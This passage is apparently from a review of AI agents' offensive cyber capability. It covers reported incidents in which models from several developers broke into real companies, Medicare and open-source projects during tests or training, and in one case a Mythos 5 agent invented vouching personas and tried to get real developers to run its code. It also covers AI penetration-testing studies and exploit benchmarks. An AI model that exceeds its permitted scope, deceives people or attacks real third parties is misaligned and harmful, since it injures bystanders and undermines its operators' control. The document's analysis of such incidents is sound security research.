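Irregular's exercises also led models from OpenAI, Meta and Google into real systems. These companies have published much less than Anthropic has, and some of it came out only after journalists asked.

In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described an exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. One of its models broke into the real website through what OpenAI calls a basic vulnerability, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI rules out a zero-day but doesn't name the class of flaw or say whether the model saw any code.

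This incident is so similar to the Opus 4.7 incident that the victim may have been the same company, but neither developer names it. If so, adding up the disclosures would overstate the number of organisations affected. Either way, one firm's exercises account for a large part of the recorded cases, so they are hardly independent observations of what AI agents do.

Meta's case is harder to assess. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed people who said that the Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces from CNN's report, Meta said that the model "exploited a security vulnerability" much as other companies' models had. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*,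 called the statement very brief and vague. That criticism is fair, because the vulnerability Meta described could have been anything from a default password to an undiscovered flaw.

The comparison with other companies suggests that the incidents were simple. Irregular also said that they did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular has reasons to prefer that description, but nothing the developers have published about its exercises contradicts it.

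Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to the passages Willison quotes from the newspaper, Gemini guessed passwords in one case until it got into a protected system. In the other two, it logged in with credentials it found in a public repository. None of these break-ins required a programming error in the systems.

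A repository normally contains code, so Gemini may well have had some in front of it, but the quoted passages mention only credentials.

Google said that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the incidents since July and said it hadn't disclosed them because they caused no harm. Other developers may have withheld cases for the same reason if no journalist asked about them, so the public list is probably incomplete. The list could also be skewed, though the direction isn't obvious, because a developer might not disclose a guessed password that seems trivial or a previously unknown flaw that is embarrassing.

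### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in late July. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against people or services outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

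In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It proposed a change and invented people to vouch for it. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run what it had written. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent mistook two developers unconnected to the test for legitimate targets because some keywords and network names happened to match.

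A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. The agent came closest to a successful intrusion when a suspicious member of the public ran the code, but that person used an isolated environment meant for such code. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to AISI's technical report, part of which Willison reproduces.

This case adds little to the claim that models can attack systems without source code. The project was open source, so the agent could read all of its code, and it didn't exploit a flaw in the software. It instead targeted the people who decide which changes to accept, which is a different ability, though it may turn out to be an important one.

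GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions are no better evidence of discovery. OpenAI says the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also set up an internet-accessible server containing an exploit for a known vulnerability in software on the test range, but the setup did not work.

AISI reports that agents went outside the test in about 8% of runs. Few of these disclosures give such a rate, but it doesn't measure how often agents would succeed in breaking into something. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained effort by that agent.

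In some runs, the instructions also gave the agent the false impression that no solution existed within the bounds of the exercise. The agents had no explicit rules about how they could use the internet. Neither problem fully explains the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

### Cases outside hacking exercises

OpenAI's agents have also broken into systems when nobody had asked them to hack anything. The most serious case seems to be a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, through its online portal. Willison quotes journalist Victoria Kim's report from the Australian parliament, in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer describes monitoring added since the breach. The monitoring lets staff stop a model's training if the model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, which suggests that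 the breach happened during training.

The quoted remark is about the response, not how the agent got in. The agent could have found an unknown flaw, logged in with a password from a public file, or used a page that should have required a login but didn't. The seriousness of a breach of a national health system depends on what the system holds, which doesn't show how hard it was to get in, so a serious breach isn't necessarily strong evidence of capability.

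Willison also points to a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who allege that in May OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the public registry for software written in Ruby. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then looked for similar activity on its own sites. It found unauthorised edits, heavy traffic and "some unsuccessful attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool". Organisations rarely publish failed attempts like these.

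Some incidents that news reports group with intrusions aren't intrusions. In October the New York Times reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. The agents shouldn't have submitted them, but they didn't have to bypass any protections to do so.

### Deliberate attacks

In the deliberate cases, by contrast, people chose the victims and intended the harm. The main uncertainty is how much the model contributed.

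Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. According to The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again*, the hackers automated roughly 30 attacks on corporations and governments that September, and Anthropic put the automated share at up to 80–90%.

That percentage describes how the attackers and the model divided the work. A campaign could be 90% automated and still rely entirely on published exploits against unpatched machines. The percentage also depends on what one counts. If an attack takes a thousand steps and a person decides only whom to attack and what to steal, the person's share of the steps is tiny, but those decisions are what make the attack espionage. The figure of thirty counts attacks, whether or not they succeeded. The campaign is good evidence that a state-backed group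 found a commercial model useful for much of its routine work. The percentage doesn't establish that the model found any flaw its users couldn't have found themselves, or that it worked without source code.

In the other case, Google stopped hackers who were using AI to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability, as Morningstar's *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* reported in May 2026. Google's threat analysts attributed the exploit to criminals. This is the only case in this section with an acknowledged zero-day.

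Even if the flaw was new, that does not show who found it. The criminals may have asked a model to search for vulnerabilities, or one of them may have found the flaw by hand and used the model only to write the exploit. An analyst who recovers an exploit usually does not have the conversation that produced it, so it is difficult to tell which happened, or whether the model was reading source code, a decompiled binary or only a server's replies.

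An AI developer investigating misuse of its own model can see more of the model's role, because it can read what users asked and how the model answered. Anthropic could do this for GTG-1002, but no new flaw has been established in that case. The model's role is harder to see in the other deliberate case, which did involve a new flaw.

### Persistence, speed and discovery

An agent can get in with a guessed password or a leaked key by trying repeatedly or looking where the owner hadn't, without finding a previously unknown flaw. The lack of source code hardly mattered in these cases, as with the stolen keys at Hugging Face. They therefore can't support a claim that agents can discover new flaws without source code.

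These incidents are strong evidence of persistence. Opus 4.7 made 1,800 unsuccessful attempts to solve its exercise and then carried on elsewhere. Mythos 5 spent most of its session on the tedious task of registering an account. Few human intruders would have had the patience to do this for something as small as a line of hidden text.

Evidence of the agents' speed is limited. The attack on Hugging Face can be timed to the minute, but for most of these incidents the developers have published no comparable timeline, and nobody had a skilled person attack the same targets for comparison. In one incident, an agent took about 25 actions to get from finding a website to copying its users' addresses, which looks quick, although a competent human might not have needed many more on a site that weak.

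The agents may have been able to find harder flaws than the ones they used. An agent that discovers a working password has no reason to look for a subtle memory error, so an easy entry shows only the minimum it can do. OpenAI's agents exploited zero-days in Artifactory when they had no simpler way to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's already had an open route. Measuring how well agents discover new flaws would require closing the easy routes first, which real organisations rarely do.

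Willison concluded from the Hugging Face attack that the best models will find an exploit if one exists, but two other results are some evidence against this. Opus 4.7 didn't find a way into its fictional company, though one presumably existed, since Irregular had built the company as an exercise. The research model scanned about 9,000 machines and got into one organisation. Neither result refutes him, because scanning a machine is far from a determined attack on it, and Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model by the time of the disclosure. But both fit better with an agent that tries many possible ways in and uses the ones left unsecured.

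The table sets the cases against the four properties. "Unclear" means that the available evidence does not settle the point.

| Case | New flaw? | Code the agent could read | Live and defended? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one company | No complex flaw; basic techniques | None mentioned | Live; defences apparently weak | Set a hacking exercise with a fictional target |
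| Claude Mythos 5, a security company | No; the company's scanner exposed credentials | None mentioned | Live; the scanner ran untrusted code | Set a hacking exercise; the model did not aim at this victim |
| Anthropic's research model, one company | Possibly, but of a very familiar kind (SQL injection) | Unclear; a debug page exposed credentials | Live; defences unclear | Set a hacking exercise; the original target shut down |
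| Early Claude Opus 4.6, one outside party | First entry unclear; then a password in a file | Unclear | Live; defences unclear | Set a hacking exercise; a harness fault kept the model from quitting |
| OpenAI model, one website | No zero-day; a basic vulnerability, then credentials | Unclear | Live; defences unclear | Set a hacking exercise with a fictional target |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | No; guessed passwords and public credentials | Unclear; two cases involved a public repository | Live; protected by logins | Set a hacking exercise |
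| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, one company | Unclear | Unclear | Live; defences unclear | Ran a security test |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare | Unclear | Unclear | Live; defences unclear | Apparently ran a training task |
| AISI's runs, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No; deception, a leaked token and a known vulnerability | All of the open-source project's code | Live; a human reviewer stopped the main attack | Set a hacking exercise and allowed internet access |
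| GTG-1002, roughly 30 attacks | Unclear | Unclear | Real organisations; defences unclear | Ran the campaign; the model did up to 80% to 90% of the work |
| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Planned the attack; the model's share is unclear |

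## AI penetration testers against live networks and websites

Since 2025, researchers and security companies have let AI agents attack live networks and websites with the owners' permission, and some have published how many of the agents' findings were correct. These tests can show how often an agent fails and how it compares with a skilled person attacking the same target. Developers' accounts of accidental intrusions rarely show how often the agent failed, and none includes a human comparison.

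### Permission and proof

In a penetration test, the owner of a system agrees with the testers beforehand which machines they may touch and which actions are off limits. In a bug bounty, a company publishes its rules, and anyone who follows them may look for flaws and claim a payment for being the first to report one. A vulnerability disclosure programme usually pays nothing, but the organisation running it promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The HackerOne platform hosts such programmes for many companies and ranks the people who report to them.

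The rules differ between programmes. Some exclude flaws in software that the company bought from someone else, and some forbid automated scanners.

A tester's report contains the steps to reproduce the flaw and evidence of what an attacker would gain. Staff then repeat the steps and sort the report, a process called triage. On HackerOne they may accept it, mark it as a duplicate of an earlier report, or label it "informative", which roughly means the observation is correct but the company won't act on it. Duplicates earn nothing, but they are decent evidence of skill because the flaw was real.

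Triage is a useful outside check because a company has no reason to overrate a report it may have to pay for. But it doesn't show that a flaw was hard to find, since an unchanged default password can pass as easily as a subtle error in the company's own code.

### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of people and agents on a live network. The tests took place on the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Seven sections were open to the internet, and five required a private connection. The university scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for repairing them. Testers received an ordinary student's account. The agents' instructions listed the permitted addresses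 and a login but included no source code.

The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Several had previously found serious flaws in software with hundreds of thousands of users.

The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model plans the work and gives tasks to sub-agents, with instructions written for each task. A separate module tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used five supervisor models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Six existing agents attacked the same network for comparison.

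Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity. The complexity score was D + E if the tester exploited the flaw, where D is the difficulty of detecting it and E the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a scale from 1 to 10. If the tester only verified the flaw, the score was D − 0.2E. Severity added 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Exploiting a default password on a server's management controller, a critical flaw, earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. One participant apparently confirmed an unprotected remote screen on a workstation without exploiting it, and earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4.

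| Tester | Reports | Valid | Total score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

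The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its result depends little on the unusual scoring formula. Three of the existing agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as the two that refused, so the difference came from the harness and its instructions.

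Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) combines the cost of one version of the agent with the ranking of another. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and outscored five of the ten people, one of them by 0.2 points. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the researcher who watched every session or the IT staff who monitored the network.

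### What ARTEMIS found and missed

Most of the flaws ARTEMIS found were routine, such as default passwords, file shares open to anyone and outdated software. Such flaws are dangerous, and five of the better version's nine valid findings were critical. But finding them required little of the kind of discovery OpenAI claimed after the Hugging Face intrusion.

ARTEMIS missed flaws that some human testers found in what appear to be the university's own web applications, including an SQL injection that exposed users' credentials. The lack of source code matters most in custom software like this, because no public database lists its flaws.

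Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, but found the SQL injection only with the strongest. They conclude that ARTEMIS had missed the flaws because it had trouble recognising where they might be, not because it couldn't carry out the attacks. That seems plausible, but ARTEMIS got only one attempt at each level of hint.

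One of the four was a remote-control device that gave anyone with a browser control of Windows machines. Eight of the ten people found it. ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line and struggled with graphical pages, reported two minor misconfigurations on the device and moved on. It also falsely reported successful logins because the server returned a success code even when sending the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

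Modern browsers refused to open an old management controller because of its outdated encryption, and the human testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in using the command line. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel, whereas one of the strongest human testers noted a suspicious directory server and never went back to it.

### Why the comparison is rare, and its limits

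Few owners would agree to such an experiment. A large scan can slow services that people depend on, an attack on a database can alter its contents, and a successful exploit may expose private data. The university had to approve the work and repair the flaws before publication. The researchers could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

Tests on invented targets are a poor substitute for tests on live networks. On Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. The choice of harness can evidently matter a great deal across thousands of machines, even if it hardly matters on a short puzzle. Gray Swan employs some of the study's authors, and its *Conducting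 The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* contrasts the result with earlier assessments that judged fully autonomous security systems premature.

Even so, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that ten people are too few for meaningful statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS also seems to have had only one scored run. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that a single run rarely represents an agent's expected performance, because small early variations can lead it down a quite different path. ARTEMIS might therefore have ranked first or fifth in a second run.

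The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show whether ARTEMIS would have escaped notice. The time limit may also have favoured the agents, because most penetration tests last a week or two and the best human testers were more inclined than ARTEMIS to build on a foothold.

According to an appendix, Lin and colleagues compared an ARTEMIS run with the work of a strong human participant and designed a second version of the harness "based on this analysis". The paper doesn't make clear whether this was the version that came second. If it was, its designers had already seen how a good tester approached this network, which casts further doubt on the result.

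A live network also comes with no complete list of its flaws. The ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws between them, most of which only one or two people noticed, so there were probably others that nobody found. The scores rank the testers against one another but don't measure what share of the network's flaws each one found.

### XBOW's record on public websites

XBOW, a start-up that sells an AI penetration tester of the same name, has tried its product on far more live targets, though most of the evidence comes from the company itself. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the system first found zero-days in open-source programs with access to their source code. Other security researchers asked how it would do on live sites without the code, so the company entered it on HackerOne without any inside knowledge.

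In June 2025 XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. Jacobs, in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard*, reported that its reputation score was nearly 25% above the closest human's. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reported that XBOW had also come first worldwide for the second quarter and that the company would stop pursuing the ranking.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When the company published its figures, the programmes had resolved 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid but not yet fixed them. Of the remaining reports, 158 were new or awaiting review, 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 were not applicable. The programmes had therefore accepted about four in ten reports. Counting duplicates as real flaws raises the share to about six in ten. XBOW claims that programme owners confirmed every submission, but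 its own breakdown contradicts this.

The ranking rewards output across many targets, so it doesn't show that XBOW would beat a good human tester on any one of them. A high place can also require few accepted reports. *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), from another vendor, FireCompass, describes agents that took third place on a quarterly US board. The programmes accepted 19 of the 150 reports the agents submitted from April to June 2026, and 58 were duplicates. At $5,000 a month, each accepted report cost only about $800.

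XBOW describes its system as needing no human input. It would fall around A4 or A5 on Lbath and colleagues' scale of automation, because software also ranked the possible targets by how promising they looked. People still helped to interpret the programmes' rules, though not always successfully, and one programme expelled XBOW for using an automatic scanner. Staff also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools.

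The most transferable part of XBOW's method is probably how it checks findings. A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, so XBOW passes each finding to what it calls a validator. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the code runs. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW prefers fixed tests like this to a second model's opinion. XBOW acknowledges, however, that some validators do use a language model. The NYU article also puts the number of vulnerabilities at 285, which matches none of the totals XBOW published.

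XBOW's strongest claim to discovery is a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, a commercial VPN product, that affected more than 2,000 machines. The product's source code is not public, so XBOW's system appears to have found the flaw from outside, but XBOW's summary does not specify whether the system had examined a copy of the program.

### Outside evidence about XBOW

Independent companies triaged XBOW's reports and accepted over 400, which is good evidence that the system finds real flaws in live websites. It is weaker evidence that the system works alone, because the companies saw only the reports that XBOW's staff had approved.

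Aikido, a competitor of XBOW, paid the security firm Doyensec to compare the two on an open-source web application. Pedhapati's *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido* relays the result that 24 of XBOW's 25 findings were real, compared with 17 of Aikido's 19. The XBOW figure deserves some trust because Aikido had no interest in paying for a result that favored its competitor, even though Pedhapati's own company competes with both. But the application's code was public, so the result supports XBOW's accuracy more than its ability to work without code.

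The sceptical evidence concerns flaws that depend on how a business works. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that AI is good at finding familiar bugs at scale. She considers it less reliable at spotting a refund process that someone can abuse, or several harmless-looking behaviours that together let someone take over an account. The invented theatre's two ticketing flaws are this kind of problem. Sprague's company sells access to human researchers, so she has a financial interest in this view, but Jacobs reported the same weakness in XBOW a year earlier.

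### Newer models with and without the code

XBOW also tests new models in its own harness against old versions of open-source applications with known flaws. In April, Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months after GPT-5, did better without source code than GPT-5 did with it.

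In May XBOW published its tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known mainly for its work on source code. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, found that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 without the source code and 55% fewer with it. Taking away the running website hurt performance more than taking away the code did, even though XBOW had chosen flaws that a reader could find from the code alone.

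If this result holds more widely, black-box testers are at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. But XBOW sells black-box testing, and Ziegler presents the finding as an argument for the product.

The benchmark's applications were open source and their flaws were already known, so a model may have seen both the code and the flaws in training. XBOW's tests "without source code" are therefore weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim than tests on a company's closed service would be.

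In a test summarised by PentesterLab (2026), Eddie Zhang avoided part of this problem by using an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. The autonomous agent Strix searched for almost 12 hours and missed it. One failure by one agent can't outweigh XBOW's averages, but it suggests that tests on known flaws may overstate what agents can do.

Testing live sites also requires judging which actions are safe, a skill that benchmarks seldom measure. XBOW asked models to decide whether a script could run without harming the target. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, worse than Opus 4.6 at 81.2%, partly because it applied the rules literally while Opus 4.6 followed their intent. The cases were deliberately borderline, but a company running an agent on its payment system would still want much higher accuracy. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires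 human intervention* (2026) reports that vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

### Starting from the code

Some penetration testers begin with the source code and then attack the running system. Ed Skoudis of SANS, which trains security specialists, has led such work for 15 years. At first, when his testers noticed odd behaviour in the running system, they would check the relevant code to see whether an exploitable flaw caused it.

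With AI, the team reversed the order. A model first maps the program and picks out sensitive areas, such as the code that checks who a user is and what they may do. It lists possible flaws, and the testers narrow the list over several rounds. The model then copies the suspect code into a small private test environment, develops an exploit there and, under human supervision, tries it on the real target. In one demonstration, the model built the test environment in about a minute, for a program that had about 1.7 million lines of code and much of its interface in Chinese.

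Source code helps with all three difficulties of black-box testing. Testers can narrow their search, get detailed feedback from a private copy of the program, and be fairly sure an exploit works before they use it on a live system. They can also tell the client which part of the program to repair.

Skoudis writes that his team commonly finds five critical flaws on the first day of testing a system that a skilled person had tested the year before. The flaws are of familiar kinds, such as ways to bypass a login or reach another customer's data, but they occur in obscure sequences of steps where people may not look. The figure is impressive but doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The systems may have changed during the year, and it's unclear how much of the result is due to the code and how much to the model. SANS also sells a course on the method.

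Testers also need permission to give the model the code. Skoudis advises them to check their contracts and the client's rules on confidential data before uploading anything.

### Whether newer results have overtaken ARTEMIS

The models in the ARTEMIS study date from 2025, and results on practice targets have improved considerably since then. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on three practice machines, and it broke into all three. An older system with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 never finished two of them. The comparison shows a trend but doesn't establish its cause, because both the harness and the model changed and solutions for all three machines are public.

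Researchers disagree somewhat about what now holds agents back. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. But when Lovelace and colleagues gave their agents a better record of earlier findings, it didn't help. In the failed runs they examined, the older system usually had the information it needed but never turned it into a plan. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) suggests that agents have trouble with exploration as well as planning. Agents in that benchmark found some previously unknown flaws in realistic web applications, but most did much better when the testers told them which pages were vulnerable.

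The most recent test under conditions resembling a live system used Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network that AISI built without planting an attack path in it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, failed every time. The agents had to devise new techniques and build some of their own tools, which goes well beyond using factory passwords, as ARTEMIS did for many of its points.

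But Zero Energy had no human users or defenders, and a set-up mistake made its protected machines easier for the agents to reach than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

The December 2025 study is therefore probably out of date as a measure of what the best agents can do. Its ranking of agents against people is harder to replace, because no published study appears to have put professionals and agents using the 2026 models on the same live network. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that AI-assisted teams were faster on hacking-contest problems but that the top human team solved more of them. Neither that contest nor Zero Energy compared professionals and agents on the same live network.

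## ExploitGym and benchmarks with and without source code

Tests on live networks are rare, and nobody can repeat one exactly. Most published figures on models' hacking ability therefore come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that different models attempt under similar conditions. OpenAI's models were working on one benchmark, ExploitGym, when they broke into Hugging Face. ExploitGym measures a difficult and dangerous skill, but it gives agents the source code and a description of the flaw, so it can't show whether a model would find an unknown way into a service whose code it can't see.

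### What an agent gets and what it has to do

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 tasks, each built on a flaw in real software that had already been found and fixed. Some co-authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

For each task, the agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version, the compiled binary, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The input might make the program crash, which proves that the flaw exists but is of little use to an attacker. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs the attacker's commands. By default, the agent doesn't get the patch that fixed the flaw, because the patch would reveal the cause.

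Most of the flaws are memory errors, such as writing a few bytes past the end of the space a program has reserved. To exploit one, an attacker has to work out what lies nearby in memory while the program runs, which the source code alone doesn't show. In one task, the five-line input crashed a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine meant for developers but caused only a harmless error message in the released version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake and built a complete exploit for the released version. Google's automated testing reported the flaw after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 presumably didn't remember it.

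The check for success has two parts. Each target holds a flag, generated for that run, which the agent can read only by running code with rights it shouldn't have. But the agent might get the flag through an easier flaw than the one assigned, so a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two such judges on 58 runs that people had also labelled. GPT-5.5 agreed with the people on all 58, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, wrongly accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw in the other two.

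The tasks come from three kinds of software. Ordinary programs, such as the video converter FFmpeg, account for 520 tasks. Most of these come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records the crashes. Another 185 tasks come from V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and 193 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Modern systems have protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. One protection loads a program at random addresses so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Another places a secret value in memory so that the program can detect an overwrite. V8 has a sandbox that limits what an attacker can reach from a corrupted object. Wang and colleagues can switch such protections on or off, and ran the main test with them off.

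### Scores and budgets

Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections on and reran each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Captured the flag | Solved, using the assigned flaw | Still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
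| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The best model solved about 17% of the tasks, and protections already present on most computers stopped more than two-thirds of its exploits. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but writing 45 working exploits against protected software would take a human specialist a lot of work.

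The scores depend heavily on the time allowed. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, the number it solved kept rising throughout. Opus 4.6 solved around 15 within the first half hour and almost none after that. A two-hour limit therefore understates the difference between the two models.

The top two models weren't tested and scored in quite the same way. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only the Claude judge scored Anthropic's runs. That judge erred towards leniency when its verdicts were compared with people's, so the figure of 157 may be slightly high. The developers had turned off their safety filters for the test. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

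The gap between the first two columns of numbers is the closest ExploitGym comes to measuring discovery. GPT-5.5 captured the flag through an unassigned flaw 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times, none of which count towards the main score. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched for another. But the agents had the source code, and because the software was out of date, they may already have known some of these other flaws.

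### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

OpenAI's incident report says ExploitGym measures whether a model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities. "Discover" is misleading when the agent starts with a description of the flaw. A high score suggests that a model could turn a published flaw into a working attack before everyone has installed the patch. It provides little evidence about whether the model could have found the flaw itself, and none about whether it could have succeeded without the source code.

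A low score on ExploitGym wouldn't rule out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face either. The agents got in by abusing a file format and a template engine, which didn't require the careful memory manipulation that makes most ExploitGym tasks hard.

The agents were also looking for solutions to CyberGym, a related benchmark that covers an earlier step. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects, and ExploitGym draws many of its tasks from this collection. In CyberGym's main task, the agent gets the code and a description of the flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. A program then runs the input on the versions from before and after the patch, and the agent succeeds if only the unpatched version crashes.

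CyberGym has four levels of information. At the hardest, level 0, the agent gets no description and may look for any flaw in the code. Level 2 adds the place where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the patch. Level 0 tests discovery, but the agent can still read the source code. In the same study, agents searched 431 open-source projects this way, and the study found 34 zero-days in total. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses 920 flaws in open-source projects and covers finding, proving and repairing them.

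In 2025, the best models solved only about 20% of CyberGym's main task. LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores, now lists Mythos Preview at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Scores that high can hide differences between models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores on several older benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, and ExploitGym helped reveal the gap.

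ExploitBench scores how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model can discover flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, Mythos Preview reached the highest stage on 21 of them, with occasional hints from people, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims 100% for that newer model. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the model gets the flaws, the patches and debugging tools, and that the score combines five attempts at each flaw. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the security company that helped create ExploitBench, told Infosecurity Magazine that the results may not carry over to web applications.

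Finding a flaw may well be harder than exploiting it. EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints about a flaw's location raised the agents' success at exploiting it from 63% to 96%. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) argues that black-box tests of the whole attack can make agents look worse at exploitation than they are, because an agent that never finds the flaw has no chance to exploit it.

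### Impossible tasks and leaked answers

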